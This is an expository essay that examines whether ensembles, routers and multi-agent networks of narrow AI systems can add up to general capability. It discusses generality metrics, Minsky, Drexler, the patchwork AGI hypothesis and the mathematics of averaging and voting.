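# Whether combining narrow AI systems produces general capability

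## What is combined, and what would count as general capability

Many AI systems now consist of several models. A forecasting service may ask five language models the same question and take the median answer. Other firms send each request to the model that handles that kind of request best, or let agents (models that can act, such as by searching the web or running code) divide a long job among themselves. Developers build these combinations mostly to raise accuracy or cut costs. The practice also bears on the older question of whether systems that are each good at one kind of thing can together do things across many domains that none of them can do alone.

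*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a group of AI agents that can do financial analysis although no member can do it alone. A request goes to an orchestrator, the component that decides which model does what and how to combine the results. One agent searches for market news and company filings. Another, specialised in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and a third, which can run code, works out the trends. The orchestrator then writes the report.

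The case is an illustration rather than an experiment, and it doesn't show where the capability comes from. The three agents differ in their tools at least as much as in their skills, and Tomašev and colleagues note that agents in such groups may be copies of a single base model. If they are, one copy with all three tools might well write the same report. The orchestrator also does a lot of the work, since it has to identify what a financial report needs, split the job sensibly and interpret the results. The capability could therefore come from combining narrow parts or from a broad model that uses them. Only the first would support the hypothesis that Tomašev and colleagues call patchwork AGI, in which general intelligence first appears in a network of agents none of which is general by itself.

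### Narrow systems and general capability

A narrow system is trained or built to perform well in one domain or on one kind of task, and performs poorly or not at all outside it. General capability is competence across many different domains, including on tasks the system was not specifically prepared for. That last condition goes back to the early literature on artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes a definition from a 2007 book that required an AGI to learn to solve problems unknown to it when it was built.

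Systems can also fall between the two. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a matter of degree and propose five grades. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarizes the lowest grade as an agent that has mastered a single game and cannot carry its skill over even to closely related domains, and the highest as one that can do every cognitive task humans do. Where to draw a line within this range depends partly on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts models that predict the structure of diverse classes of molecules as general-purpose, because people can adapt them to a variety of tasks. By the definition above, such a model is narrow, because it cannot work with a contract or a travel plan.

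### How to measure breadth

An average score is a poor measure of breadth. In *I.G.*, a report on the concept of generality, Hernández-Orallo (2018) compares two agents on five tasks. One scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on every task, while the other is perfect on four and gets zero on the fifth. Both average 0.80, but most people would call the first more general.

Scoring evenly across tasks is also a poor guide to generality, because tasks differ in difficulty. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) gives a later example in which two agents both average 0.625 over six tasks. The first scores something on every task. The second fails two tasks completely and looks like a specialist, but it is the more general of the two. The tasks it fails are hard, and when items are sorted by difficulty,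 it is consistently good on easy ones and drops off sharply as they get harder. The first agent is erratic at every level of difficulty and fails every item in one subdomain, including easy ones. On this view, a fully general agent covers all tasks up to some level of difficulty. How high that level is, which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call capability, is a separate question.

Let $\psi(h)$ be the share of tasks of difficulty $h$ that the agent solves. Capability is the area under this curve, $\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh$. The spread, $S = \sqrt{2M - \Psi^2}$, where $M = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh$, measures how far the agent's successes scatter towards hard tasks while easier ones go unsolved. Generality is $1/S$. If an agent solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond, then $\Psi = 5$, $M = 12.5$ and the spread is zero, so generality is infinite. An agent that solves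 half the tasks at every difficulty up to 10 and none beyond has the same capability, 5, but $M = 25$, so its spread is 5 and its generality is 0.2.

Capability and generality can also differ in real systems. On letter-series puzzles, in which the solver continues a sequence of letters, two simple programs built around arithmetic progressions reached high capability but were less general than most human participants. They solved some difficult series of the kind they were written for but missed easy ones that followed another pattern.

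A system needs both high capability and high generality to count as generally capable. An assistant that can do a very wide range of trivial things scores as highly general, and Hernández-Orallo (2019) points out in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* that even an agent that fails at everything is, formally, completely general. The result also depends on how one measures difficulty. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rated the same flower-classification task on two difficulty scales, the correlation between capability and generality across several hundred classifiers was negative on one scale and slightly positive on the other.

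An ability profile is a more detailed alternative. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate how much a task demands of each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, and rate models on the same scales. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of this work, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o would succeed on unfamiliar tasks. In Zhou and colleagues' simplest example, a system with four abilities at levels (1, 2, 4, 2) will fail a task that demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because its second ability is at level 2 and the task requires level 4.

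Suppose the system in that illustration is paired with a second system whose profile is (1, 4, 1, 2). The second system can do the task, so it is enough to send the task there. Neither system alone can do a task that demands (0, 4, 4, 0). Together they can solve it only if it splits into pieces that each make only one of the two heavy demands. Many tasks do not split that way. For example, a proof may need legal knowledge and logical reasoning in the same step. Much of the dispute about combining narrow systems is about how many tasks can be split this way.

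If every member of a group were perfectly general, the most capable one would solve everything the others solve, and choosing among them would add nothing. Hernández-Orallo concludes that a group has more room to outperform its best member when its members are less general, depending on how the group works together.

### Three meanings of "specialised"

Papers on combining models use "specialised" in at least three senses. The simplest is a model trained for one domain, such as a chess engine, which has no skill in medicine whatever instructions it is given. One of the two test pools in *MoCo* (Feng, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a software library of 26 methods for combining language models, comes fairly close to this. It holds three language models fine-tuned on data from different domains. But fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, so each of the three probably keeps much of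 its original breadth. The pool is therefore a less clear example than three systems that were narrow from the start.

A developer can also specialise a general model by instruction, telling one copy of a language model to read documents and another to write code, and giving each the matching tool. If the developer swapped the instructions and tools, the copies would do each other's jobs. The agents in the financial-report example may be specialised in this way.

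Finally, the combined systems can be general models from different developers, which have different strengths because the developers used different data and methods. The other pool that Feng and colleagues tested consists of Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. All three can attempt mathematics, code and general-knowledge questions, with varying success on each.

Most of the evidence concerns role-playing copies of one general model or teams of different general models, and it does not settle what domain-trained systems can do together. When a team of role-playing copies finishes a task across several fields, the base model already had that breadth, and the team may have added more computation, better organisation or access to tools. When models from three companies beat any one of them, they have filled gaps in one another's knowledge or cancelled some errors, but each was already broad.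 Neither result shows that narrow systems can combine into a broad one. The failures of these teams do not carry over to domain-trained systems either, because the causes differ. Copies of one model add little to one another because they share its blind spots. A protein model and a chess engine have almost nothing in common, but neither can read the other's output or detect when the other is needed. Another component has to pass information between them and decide when to use each, and if that component is a general language model, the experiment includes a general system.

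### Ways of combining

Combinations come in two broad kinds. In an ensemble, several models answer the same question and a rule combines their answers. In a multi-agent system, agents divide a task, exchange messages or act in a shared environment. The survey *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction between ensembles, in which models have equal status, and collaborations, in which they have distinct roles. Seven techniques recur within and across these kinds.

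Averaging applies where the outputs are numbers. Several models each give a probability for some event, and the combination reports the mean or the median. Averaging can also happen at each step of text generation. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a program can average these probabilities over several models before it picks the token. This requires the models to share a vocabulary, or the program to translate between vocabularies.

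Voting takes the answer that most models give. It suits multiple-choice questions and arithmetic. *Alliance of Stochastic Routing and Reinforcement Fusion for Multi-Model Reasoning* (2026) notes that the difficulty with open-ended text is deciding when two differently worded answers are the same.

Routing sends each task, or each step of a task, to the one model expected to do it best. The router normally chooses from the question alone, before any model has answered. Only the chosen model runs, so routing takes less computation than an ensemble. *RouterEval* (2025) gives this difference some emphasis. In a cascade, a related arrangement, a small model answers first, and a larger one is used only if that answer falls below a quality threshold.

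Selection by a checker happens after the models have answered. In one set-up in *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (2026), every domain-expert model writes a full answer, and a separate reward model scores the answers for quality and picks the highest-scoring one. The result can be no better than the best of those answers, and it may be worse if the checker scores them wrongly.

In a pipeline, one model's output becomes the next model's input, as when the extracted revenue figures go to the agent that runs code. Mistakes also pass to the next model, which *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* (2025) lists among the drawbacks of exchanging text between models.

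In discussion among agents, often called debate, each model first answers independently, then reads the others' answers and revises its own, usually over a few rounds. In the version Feng and colleagues implement, a language model summarises the outcome.

Merging combines several models into a single new one by averaging their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or joining them by a more selective rule. *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems* (2026) gives as the main restriction that the models must have mostly the same architecture, which in practice often means that they descend from a common base model.

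These techniques differ in what they can add. On a single question, voting, routing and selection return an answer that some member gave, so they cannot solve a problem that no member can solve. Pipelines, discussion and merged models can produce something new. Routing can too if it works step by step, because the members together may complete a chain of steps that none could complete alone.

Despite its name, a "mixture of experts" is a single model. Some of its layers contain many sub-networks, the "experts", and a small gating network passes each token to a few of them. Developers train all the parts together, and the experts are not finished systems that could work alone. Nor do they need to correspond to fields such as law or chemistry. The approach requires full access to the model's parameters, as *Alliance of Stochastic Routing and Reinforcement Fusion for Multi-Model Reasoning* observes,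 while voting or routing among finished models does not. The success of mixture-of-experts models shows that a general system can divide work internally, but it is not evidence that separately built narrow systems become general when connected.

### Four tests

Claims that a combination is "better" or has "new" abilities can mean very different things. Four tests, in rising order of strictness, separate them:

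1. The average-member test: the combination beats the average of its members.
2. The best-member test: it beats its best single member when both may spend the same amount of computation.
3. The no-member test: it solves tasks that no member solves.
4. The breadth test: it does so across many domains, including new ones.

The average-member and best-member tests have a precedent in research on human teams. The literature reviewed in *Collective intelligence in teams* (Janssens, Meslec and Leenders, 2022) calls a team's advantage over its average member weak synergy and its advantage over its best member strong synergy. Strong synergy is rarer. According to *Cognitive Distance, Absorptive Capacity and Group Rationality*, groups are often less rational than their most rational member. A group's advantage also depends on the task. In one experiment in the review by Janssens and colleagues, groups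 of three were large enough to beat the best of three people working separately on demanding reasoning problems. In another, groups that talked while brainstorming produced fewer ideas than the same kind of people working alone and pooling their lists.

Beating the average member is a weak test of a combined AI system. Picking a member at random for each question matches the average in the long run, so any rule that picks slightly better than chance will beat it.

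The best-member test needs to give the single model as much computation as the combined system, because five models answering a question use roughly five times as much as one model of the same size. With that much computation, the single model could answer five times and take its most common answer. It should also have the same tools. Burnell and colleagues argue for evaluating an AI system as a whole, including its built-in tools and modules, but they concede that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on what surrounds it, much as if we judged a person cleverer for having a calculator.

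For narrow systems, even comparing the combination with its best member can be too easy a test. On a mixture of chess and translation problems, a chess engine or a translation program alone fails about half. A trivial router that recognises a chessboard beats both, although the combination can do only what the two programs could already do separately. For such systems, the best-member comparison is informative only within each domain.

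The no-member test closes that gap. *Cognitive synergy in groups and group-to-individual transfer of decision-making competencies* describes a human counterpart, collective induction, in which a group reaches solutions that simply aggregating its members' answers could not have produced. Feng and colleagues apply a version of the test to language models. On average, combinations solved 18.5% of the problems that none of their three fine-tuned models solved, a result the researchers call "collaborative emergence". These gains may not come from combination alone. The models answered with some randomness, so a problem that a model missed is not necessarily one it could never solve, and several of the methods train the members further before combining them. A strict version would give each unmodified member repeated attempts, up to the combination's own budget. It would also count losses, because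 a combination may solve a few problems that no member solved and still do worse overall than the best member.

To pass the breadth test, a combined system must meet the same requirement in many fields. Tomašev and colleagues propose nearly the same criterion for recognising a patchwork AGI, which is that the network routinely solves tasks no individual agent can solve, across enough cognitive domains to count as general. Those domains must include new ones, because a developer can cover any known list of fields by adding one specialist per field, but can't do this for a field nobody thought to list. Hernández-Orallo warns that a high average over many tasks may come from such a collection of special-purpose tricks.

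## Arguments that specialised parts can add up to general intelligence

The idea that general intelligence can consist of parts that are not general began as a theory of the human mind. In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky (1986) proposed that a mind is a large collection of small processes, which he called agents, each too simple to need any thought. They are far simpler than today's AI agents, and simpler even than a chess engine. Later writers applied the idea to AI products, networks of software agents and human expertise. Their arguments rest on different premises and face different objections.

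### Intelligence from parts that have none

Minsky's main example is a child building a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder starts the tower, adds blocks and decides when the tower is high enough, but it does this only by switching other agents on and off. To add a block, it switches on agents that find, get and put, and these switch on others that see, grasp, move and release. Together the agents can build a tower, though none of them could build one alone.

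Minsky argues that mindless parts, joined in the right ways, can produce a mind. His first premise is that a theory of intelligence explains nothing if one of its parts is already intelligent. He therefore checks at every step that none of the parts, which he calls agents, is intelligent, and he replaces any agent that has a complicated job with a group of simpler ones. He compares a theory with an intelligent part to a nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that had a person hidden inside. His second premise is that an ability can lie in the connections between parts. For example, six boards nailed into a box can hold a mouse because each blocks one direction, though no single board could.

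If the brain works at all like this, general intelligence can be made of narrow parts, since people have it. The argument doesn't show much about how hard it is to join the parts, and Minsky's own experience suggests that it is very hard. In the late 1960s he and Seymour Papert, a colleague at MIT, set out to build Builder as a robot with a camera and a mechanical hand. It took them and their students several years and hundreds of small programs. *Examining the Society of Mind*, a later discussion of the theory, quotes Minsky's recollection that no single method worked well. The robot could rarely make out an object's shape from vision alone and also needed knowledge of which objects were likely to be there. The project left Minsky wondering whether even a thousand such skills would let a child fill a pail with sand. He also notes that most of the human brain consists of the fibres that link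 its parts. Because evolution laid out those links and the parts grow up together, the brain is weak evidence about what happens when someone connects systems that different firms built separately.

### Services that build new services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, applies the idea to AI products. He calls his model comprehensive AI services. A service is a bounded task that an AI system performs, such as translation or image recognition, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

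1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate all human tasks, bit by bit.
2. AI research and development consists of human tasks.
3. AI will therefore come to automate its own development, including the work of creating new services.
4. A collection of services that can create new ones has no fixed limit to its range.
5. General intelligence is the capacity to learn and apply an indefinitely broad range of knowledge and abilities, so such a collection has it.

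Drexler (2019) states the conclusion in the slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*: "Automated service development is general intelligence".

The argument depends mostly on its first step, which Drexler introduces as a hypothesis. That step already assumes that AI can do every human task, including research. The rest of the argument claims that this ability could exist as many services and need not belong to a single agent.

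Drexler answers the objection that a fixed set of specialists cannot cover a field nobody thought to list. He pictures all possible tasks as a space and each service as a tile covering part of it. A program represents tasks and services as vectors (lists of numbers) and sends each task to a nearby service. Such matching was already practical at scale when he wrote, since one algorithm could find 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds on a single processor. A task that falls between tiles goes to a system that trains a new service on demand. If that fails, the task goes to a broader AI research system that uses more resources. The set of specialists can therefore grow, although the first use of a new service is slow because training takes data and computation.

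This answers the objection as stated, but it moves much of the generality into the development system, since a system that can produce a competent specialist for any field has to get something right in every field. Drexler replies that development can also be divided into jobs, such as choosing an architecture or selecting an algorithm, which narrower services can do. This repeats Minsky's argument, and it works only if the division does end in narrow parts. Drexler's own examples of automated research were fairly narrow search programs, and he expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, cites newer systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, in which a language model guides the search for new algorithms. In these systems, a general model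 deals with the unfamiliar problem.

Drexler's services are also narrow in a weaker sense than a chess engine is. He suggests that a service that only translates could still draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, so the model behind it may well be general.

### Modular services or one integrated agent

Critics of this picture argue that an integrated agent would outperform a set of services even if the services covered everything. One reason is that an owner might pay a great deal for an agent that can do an open-ended job, such as making money, with very little supervision, which a set of bounded services does not do by itself. Another is that an agent trained as a whole can choose what to learn next and use what it learns in one area to improve in others, whereas separate modules share only the information passed between them.

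Drexler replies that AI systems deliver value by delivering services, so a general agent offers nothing compelling that the services don't. Agents can be among the products, but there is little reason to build the capacity for AI development into a translation system. Keeping development separate also lets a developer test a stable product before release and pool experience from many copies, as when self-driving cars learn from millions of miles a day. These are good reasons to use services for bounded work, but open-ended work is harder to accommodate because someone has to decide which services to ask for. Drexler expects senior human decision makers to keep that role, which is a prediction about what people will choose and doesn't show that services could fill it.

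In *Position*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) make a mathematical case for specialists. They treat the world's tasks as $K$ separate clusters. The inputs in each cluster vary along at most $d_{\max}$ dimensions, far fewer than the $D$ dimensions of the full input space. With $N$ training examples, and ignoring constants, the error is about $N^{-1/D}$ for a single model and about $K N^{-1/d_{\max}}$ for a router with one specialist per cluster. Suppose $K = 10$, $D = 20$ and $d_{\max} = 5$. With a million examples, the single model does slightly better, with an error of 0.50 against 0.63. With ten billion, the specialists do much better, with an error of 0.10 against 0.32.

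Most of this advantage comes from assuming that the tasks divide perfectly, that the router makes almost no mistakes, and that the single model has to learn across all $D$ dimensions without discovering the clusters itself. A large network trained on varied data probably discovers much of that structure. Liao and colleagues then add routing error, which grows with the number of specialists, and infer that some intermediate number is best. But in their formula the specialists' error also grows with $K$ if $d_{\max}$ stays the same. An intermediate number is therefore best only if finer division makes each piece simpler, which again raises the question of how many tasks split cleanly.

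They also respond to the evidence that multi-agent systems often fail, blaming the failures on badly designed connections. This reply is only informative if one can say beforehand what a good design is. They do offer some guidance, such as placing a critic or judge after a long chain of steps to filter out accumulated errors.

### A network of cheap specialists

Tomašev and colleagues do not assume that anyone plans the whole system. Their patchwork hypothesis starts from the uneven skills of existing agents. Agents differ in their tools and scaffolding, the surrounding program that structures a model's steps. Scaffolding that helps in one domain may hurt performance in others, so it can turn a general model into a specialist in practice.

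Cost gives companies a reason to keep using specialised models. The most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so companies often settle for something cheaper that is good enough. Even if the best models become much cheaper, Tomašev and colleagues expect that custom models may still cost slightly less.

Specialised agents also need a way to find and use one another, which shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent provide. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents' skills. An agent can then pass a task to whichever agent has the best skills or tools for it, or break the task up if no single agent can do it. A central orchestrator might direct this, or agents could look up others in a directory and borrow or buy the skills they lack. If agents stay expensive to deploy, the network will remain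 sparse. If standards make them much easier to deploy and connect, it could quickly become much more complex.

The premises about cost and standards explain why such a network would exist, but they don't show that it could do anything new, because replacing an expensive model with a cheap specialist that does the same task doesn't extend what the network can do. The claim about capability depends on agents having complementary skills, and the differences between them have to last. The hypothesis is that general intelligence appears in a network *first*, so it fails if one agent acquires the missing skills before the network can combine them.

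A patchwork AGI might have no clear date of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore track three signs that a network is approaching their criterion, which is close to the breadth test: the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents complete, how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability, and whether agents form stable clusters that exchange a lot of information. The clusters are the weakest sign, since routine trade could also produce them. The worry that nobody may notice the change also motivates their proposed safeguards, which centre on controlled markets for agents.

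They concede that human participation arguably makes the hypothesis trivial, because a network that can call on people can draw on their general intelligence. They would still count a network as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it set the objectives and did the coordinating itself and gave people only narrow expert tasks or physical work. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of a mature economy of agents in which people mainly orchestrate and verify, since the weaker definition reserves coordination for machines. Even someone who only clears up a vague request, or notices that an answer makes no sense, may be supplying the general judgement that the agents lack.

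### Whether the generality sits in the coordinator

The same worry applies when the coordinator is a machine. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network could suddenly become a patchwork AGI when someone introduces a smarter orchestrator. If changing that one component is enough, the component seems to have supplied what was missing. Their alternative, a network with no central orchestrator, still needs coordination, because each agent has to recognise what it lacks, find another agent that has it and judge the result.

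In Minsky's theory, an agent called Builder builds block towers by coordinating other agents, yet it is no more intelligent than a set of switches, so coordination need not require intelligence. This works for block towers because someone, or evolution, has already broken the job into steps. For an unfamiliar task, something has to work out the steps. Experiments that change the coordinator but keep the same specialists can show how much this planning matters.

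Chang (2026) argues in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* that coordination is decisive for general intelligence. He considers large language models a necessary store of patterns, but argues that they lack a layer that connects a task to the relevant patterns, checks whether the reasoning supports the answer, keeps a record of earlier commitments, and controls when the system asserts, revises or refuses.

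He formalises the first of these functions with a score,

$$S = \rho_d - d_r - \gamma \log k,$$

where $\rho_d$ is how strongly the context supports a rule, $d_r$ is how unstable the model's output is under small changes, $k$ is the number of examples or cues in the context, and $\gamma$ sets their cost. The model follows whichever rule scores higher, the one in the context or the one from its training. When Chang showed models two examples in which a minus sign meant addition, every leading model he tested went on to answer 11 to "8 − 3". The formula describes such flips after the fact. Chang says himself that it is not yet a way of predicting them.

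In Chang's main experiment, GPT-5.1 adopted false hints on mathematics problems 11.4% of the time. Chang then added a separate judge that compared each answer with the model's own reasoning and triggered a retry when the two conflicted. The rate fell to zero, and the system still accepted 88% of valid hints. The test had only 100 problems, and the retries used extra computation. In some of the failures, the model had already worked out the right answer before it adopted the hint, so the check was recovering an ability the model had. Chang also says that coordination cannot supply patterns that a model never learned. His results support coordination as a way to make a general model more reliable, but they don't show whether it can make narrow systems general.

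Genewein and colleagues start with agents that are already general. They describe how large groups of them might form automated companies or markets and become more capable than large human organisations. The mechanisms, including delegation and division of labour, are much the same as in the patchwork hypothesis. But because the members are already general, the success of such a group would be little evidence that narrow parts can add up to general intelligence. Their remarks on present systems are more relevant here. They write that specialisation in today's AI collectives is often superficial, because it comes from giving different instructions to a generalist model, and that the gains often come from doing things in parallel. They regard it as an open question how far a group of similar language models can achieve more than its members.

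### Human expertise as an archipelago

In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) asks whether human intelligence is as unified as people suppose. He is responding to Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), who wrote that intelligence means doing "more with less", using a few compressed ideas across many problems. Their example is the inverse square law, which applies to gravity, electrostatics and sound. On their view, a huge collection of specialised calculators would not be intelligent.

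Kilov's first premise is that people are poor at this kind of transfer. In experiments from 1980, Gick and Holyoak had people read about a general who splits up his army to converge on a fortress by several roads. The participants then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The same solution works, with weak rays converging from several directions, but in one experiment only 3 of 15 people found it. In another, the researchers told people to use the story as a hint, and everyone found it.

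His second premise is that expertise is narrow even where it looks broad. Neurologists do poorly on heart cases. Chess masters lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random. Experts had more trouble than novices adapting to arbitrary rule changes in bridge and to a new tax law in accounting. Kilov concludes that experts mostly rely on a large stock of learned patterns. He argues that if we call that intelligence in people, we should also call an "archipelago" of millions of specialised modules with no unifying principles intelligent.

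I find the evidence on expertise convincing as far as it goes, but it concerns finished skills.

A neurologist who misreads a heart case can still drive, follow an argument and retrain as a cardiologist, but an archipelago of specialised parts has no obvious way to retrain like this. The tumour experiments also suggest that coordination matters, because most people who had just read the story had the relevant idea but didn't connect it to the problem until someone told them to. Kilov accepts that genuine transfer occurs, as with the inverse square law, but thinks it is rare. His example of an existing archipelago is the large language model, which is a single system trained as a whole. So even if he is right about how intelligence is structured, it doesn't follow that separately built specialists would become intelligent when connected.

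### Whether general intelligence is compact

The underlying question in this dispute is whether general intelligence is compact, meaning that one method, not itself assembled from narrow problem-solvers, works well across the domains that occur in practice. If it is, improving that method in one field would bring improvement in others, whereas a collection of narrow methods would have to be improved one by one, and progress across the board would likely be slower.

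A middle position is that a general learning process builds narrow skills as they become necessary. Kilov's evidence fits this about as well as it fits the view that intelligence is just a collection of specialised parts, because both predict that finished skills will be narrow. Evidence from the brain is also mixed. Minsky notes that some injuries destroy the ability to recognise faces but leave other visual functions intact, which suggests that parts of the brain are specialised. But in people blind from birth, the visual cortex takes on other work, such as reading braille, which suggests that these parts are flexible.

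People sometimes use the no free lunch theorem to argue against compactness. The theorem states that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all conceivable problems. But as Liao and colleagues point out, the real world presents only some of those problems, and they have a great deal of structure. The theorem doesn't settle whether one method can exploit that structure or whether it takes many.

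The middle position may be the most awkward one for combinations of narrow systems. It implies that specialists can handle most of the work on familiar tasks, but that the ability to handle new tasks belongs to whatever creates the specialists. Drexler's development services would then be the general part of his system.

### Predictions that experiments could check

If Minsky is right that connections between parts can produce general intelligence without an intelligent coordinator, a group of narrow systems directed by a language model should still handle as wide a range of tasks when simple fixed rules replace the model. If the range shrank sharply, that would suggest it had depended on the language model.

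Drexler's model predicts that a system of services can enter a field for which it has no service, build the service it needs without human help and reach competence at a reasonable cost. Testing this would require trying the system in several unrelated fields and examining its development components separately to see whether any is already general.

If the patchwork hypothesis is right, adding connections between unchanged agents should bring the network closer to passing the breadth test, and a single agent with the same tools and computation should not be able to match the network. Remarks by Genewein and colleagues suggest also comparing a group of specialists with an equally large group of identical copies. If the gains come mainly from working in parallel, the copies should do about as well as the specialists. The analysis by Liao and colleagues implies instead that the specialists'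 lead grows with more training data, if the tasks divide cleanly.

On a test of causal reasoning, leading models scored at least 96% for safety on questions about observed associations but only 20% to 75% on questions about what would have happened otherwise. Chang predicts that no model will narrow this gap to 10 points or less through scaling or reasoning training alone, and that adding a coordination layer to an unchanged model should close most of it.

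Researchers could test Kilov's comparison by changing the rules of familiar tasks. Human experts and specialised modules should both do worse at first. If the people recover after a few examples but the modules need retraining, the two kinds of expertise differ in how quickly they adapt, which matters most for new domains. Compactness also implies that further training in one field should help a system learn unrelated fields faster, whereas a collection of narrow methods should show little or no such benefit.

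## What averaging, voting and routing can add in theory

One can calculate how much a combination gains over its members through averaging, voting or routing. The gain depends as much on whether the members make the same mistakes as on how accurate they are.

### Averaging

Suppose several models estimate a quantity whose true value is $y$. Model $i$ answers $f_i$, and the ensemble reports the mean, $\bar f$. Each member's error has two parts: $f_i - y = (f_i - \bar f) + (\bar f - y)$. If we square both sides and average over the $n$ members, the cross term disappears, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. That leaves

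$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (f_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2.$$

An ensemble's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus their disagreement. Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published this identity in a 1995 paper on combining neural networks.

Because disagreement can't be negative, the squared error of an averaged answer is never higher than the average squared error of the models behind it. It can still be higher than the best model's. Suppose the true value is 100. Two models that answer 80 and 110 have squared errors of 400 and 100, which average 250. Their disagreement is 225, so their mean, 95, has a squared error of 250 minus 225, or 25. If they answer 110 and 140 instead, the disagreement is again 225, but the average squared error is 850, so the mean, 125, has a squared error of 625, compared with 100 for the better model alone.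 Averaging beat both models in the first case because their errors lay on opposite sides of the true value.

Over many questions, the useful quantity is the correlation between errors. Assume that each model's errors average zero and have variance $\sigma^2$, and that every pair of models has error correlation $\rho$. The variance of the mean contains $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, all divided by $n^2$:

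$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

With ten models and $\rho = 0$, the variance falls to $0.10\sigma^2$. With $\rho = 0.6$ it falls only to $0.64\sigma^2$, about the same as with 1.6 independent models. In general, $n$ correlated models reduce variance as much as $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones, and this number never exceeds $1/\rho$. Even at $\rho = 0.1$, as *Odds Law* (2026) points out, a thousand models do only about as well as ten independent ones.

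The formula leaves out bias. If every model underestimates the same quantity, so does the average. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates bias from random scatter in an experiment where 15 small models made order-of-magnitude estimates. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers scattered almost independently around their mean, so averaging removed the scatter. But the different models' means were wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.65 between models, on measures that limit the influence of extreme items. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers in the key changed little, which suggests that mistakes in the key don't explain the pattern.

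Mattei and Garreau (2025) proved in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* that when all members are equally good in expectation, a larger ensemble does better on average if and only if the measure of error is convex. A measure is convex if the error of a compromise between two answers is never greater than the average of their errors. Squared error is convex, but counting answers as right or wrong isn't, so voting has to be analyzed separately.

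### Voting and the jury theorem

The main result on voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. An odd number $n$ of voters choose between two options. Each is right with the same probability $p$, which is above one half, and they make their mistakes independently. The majority is then right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k},$$

which rises with $n$ and approaches 1. For three voters the sum is $3p^2 - 2p^3$, so three voters who are each right 70% of the time reach 78%. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the figure for fourteen such advisers, with ties broken fairly, as 93.8%. That is the accuracy one can expect before seeing the votes. If the fourteen split 8 to 6, the majority is right only 84.5% of the time. Only the margin matters, so an 8–6 split is no better evidence than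 two advisers who agree.

According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), the original theorem assumes that voters are equally competent, better than chance and independent, and that each picks one of exactly two options. If voters are worse than chance, the effect reverses, and a majority vote among three voters who are each right 40% of the time is right only 35% of the time.

Independence is the hardest condition for AI models to meet. It requires that, once we know the right answer, knowing that one model is wrong doesn't help us predict whether another is. Models that tend to be misled by the same questions don't meet this condition. Suppose each model is right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest, which are misleading. Each is right 78% of the time overall, and if their errors were independent, a large enough majority vote would get nearly everything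 right. Instead, a very large vote gets almost all the ordinary questions right and almost all the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy levels off at 80%. *Odds Law* proves more generally that, as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of situations in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

When models always make the same errors, a majority vote is no more accurate than a single model. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports a case close to this, in which three models made stock-trading calls with an error correlation of 0.96. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if their errors had been independent.

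### Three specialists

The jury theorem is about voters of equal competence, which is the opposite of what a group of specialists offers. Take three models that each score 90% in their own domain and 20% in the other two, with independent errors. A vote needs two correct answers. On a question from the first domain, the chance of getting them is

$$0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 + 2 \times (0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.8) + 0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 \approx 0.33.$$

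A single specialist answering questions from all three domains would average 43%, so voting here does worse than even the average member. In every domain, the two models that specialize in other domains usually outvote the one that specializes in it.

A router that always recognises the domain scores 90%. One that picks the right specialist four times in five scores $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 76\%$. On a fourth domain, where all three models score 20%, any router also scores 20%.

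| Method | Questions from the three domains | Questions from a fourth domain |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 43% | 20% |
| Vote that needs two correct answers | 33% | 10% |
| Router that is right four times in five | 76% | 20% |
| Router that always recognises the domain | 90% | 20% |
| Ideal router | 94% | 49% |

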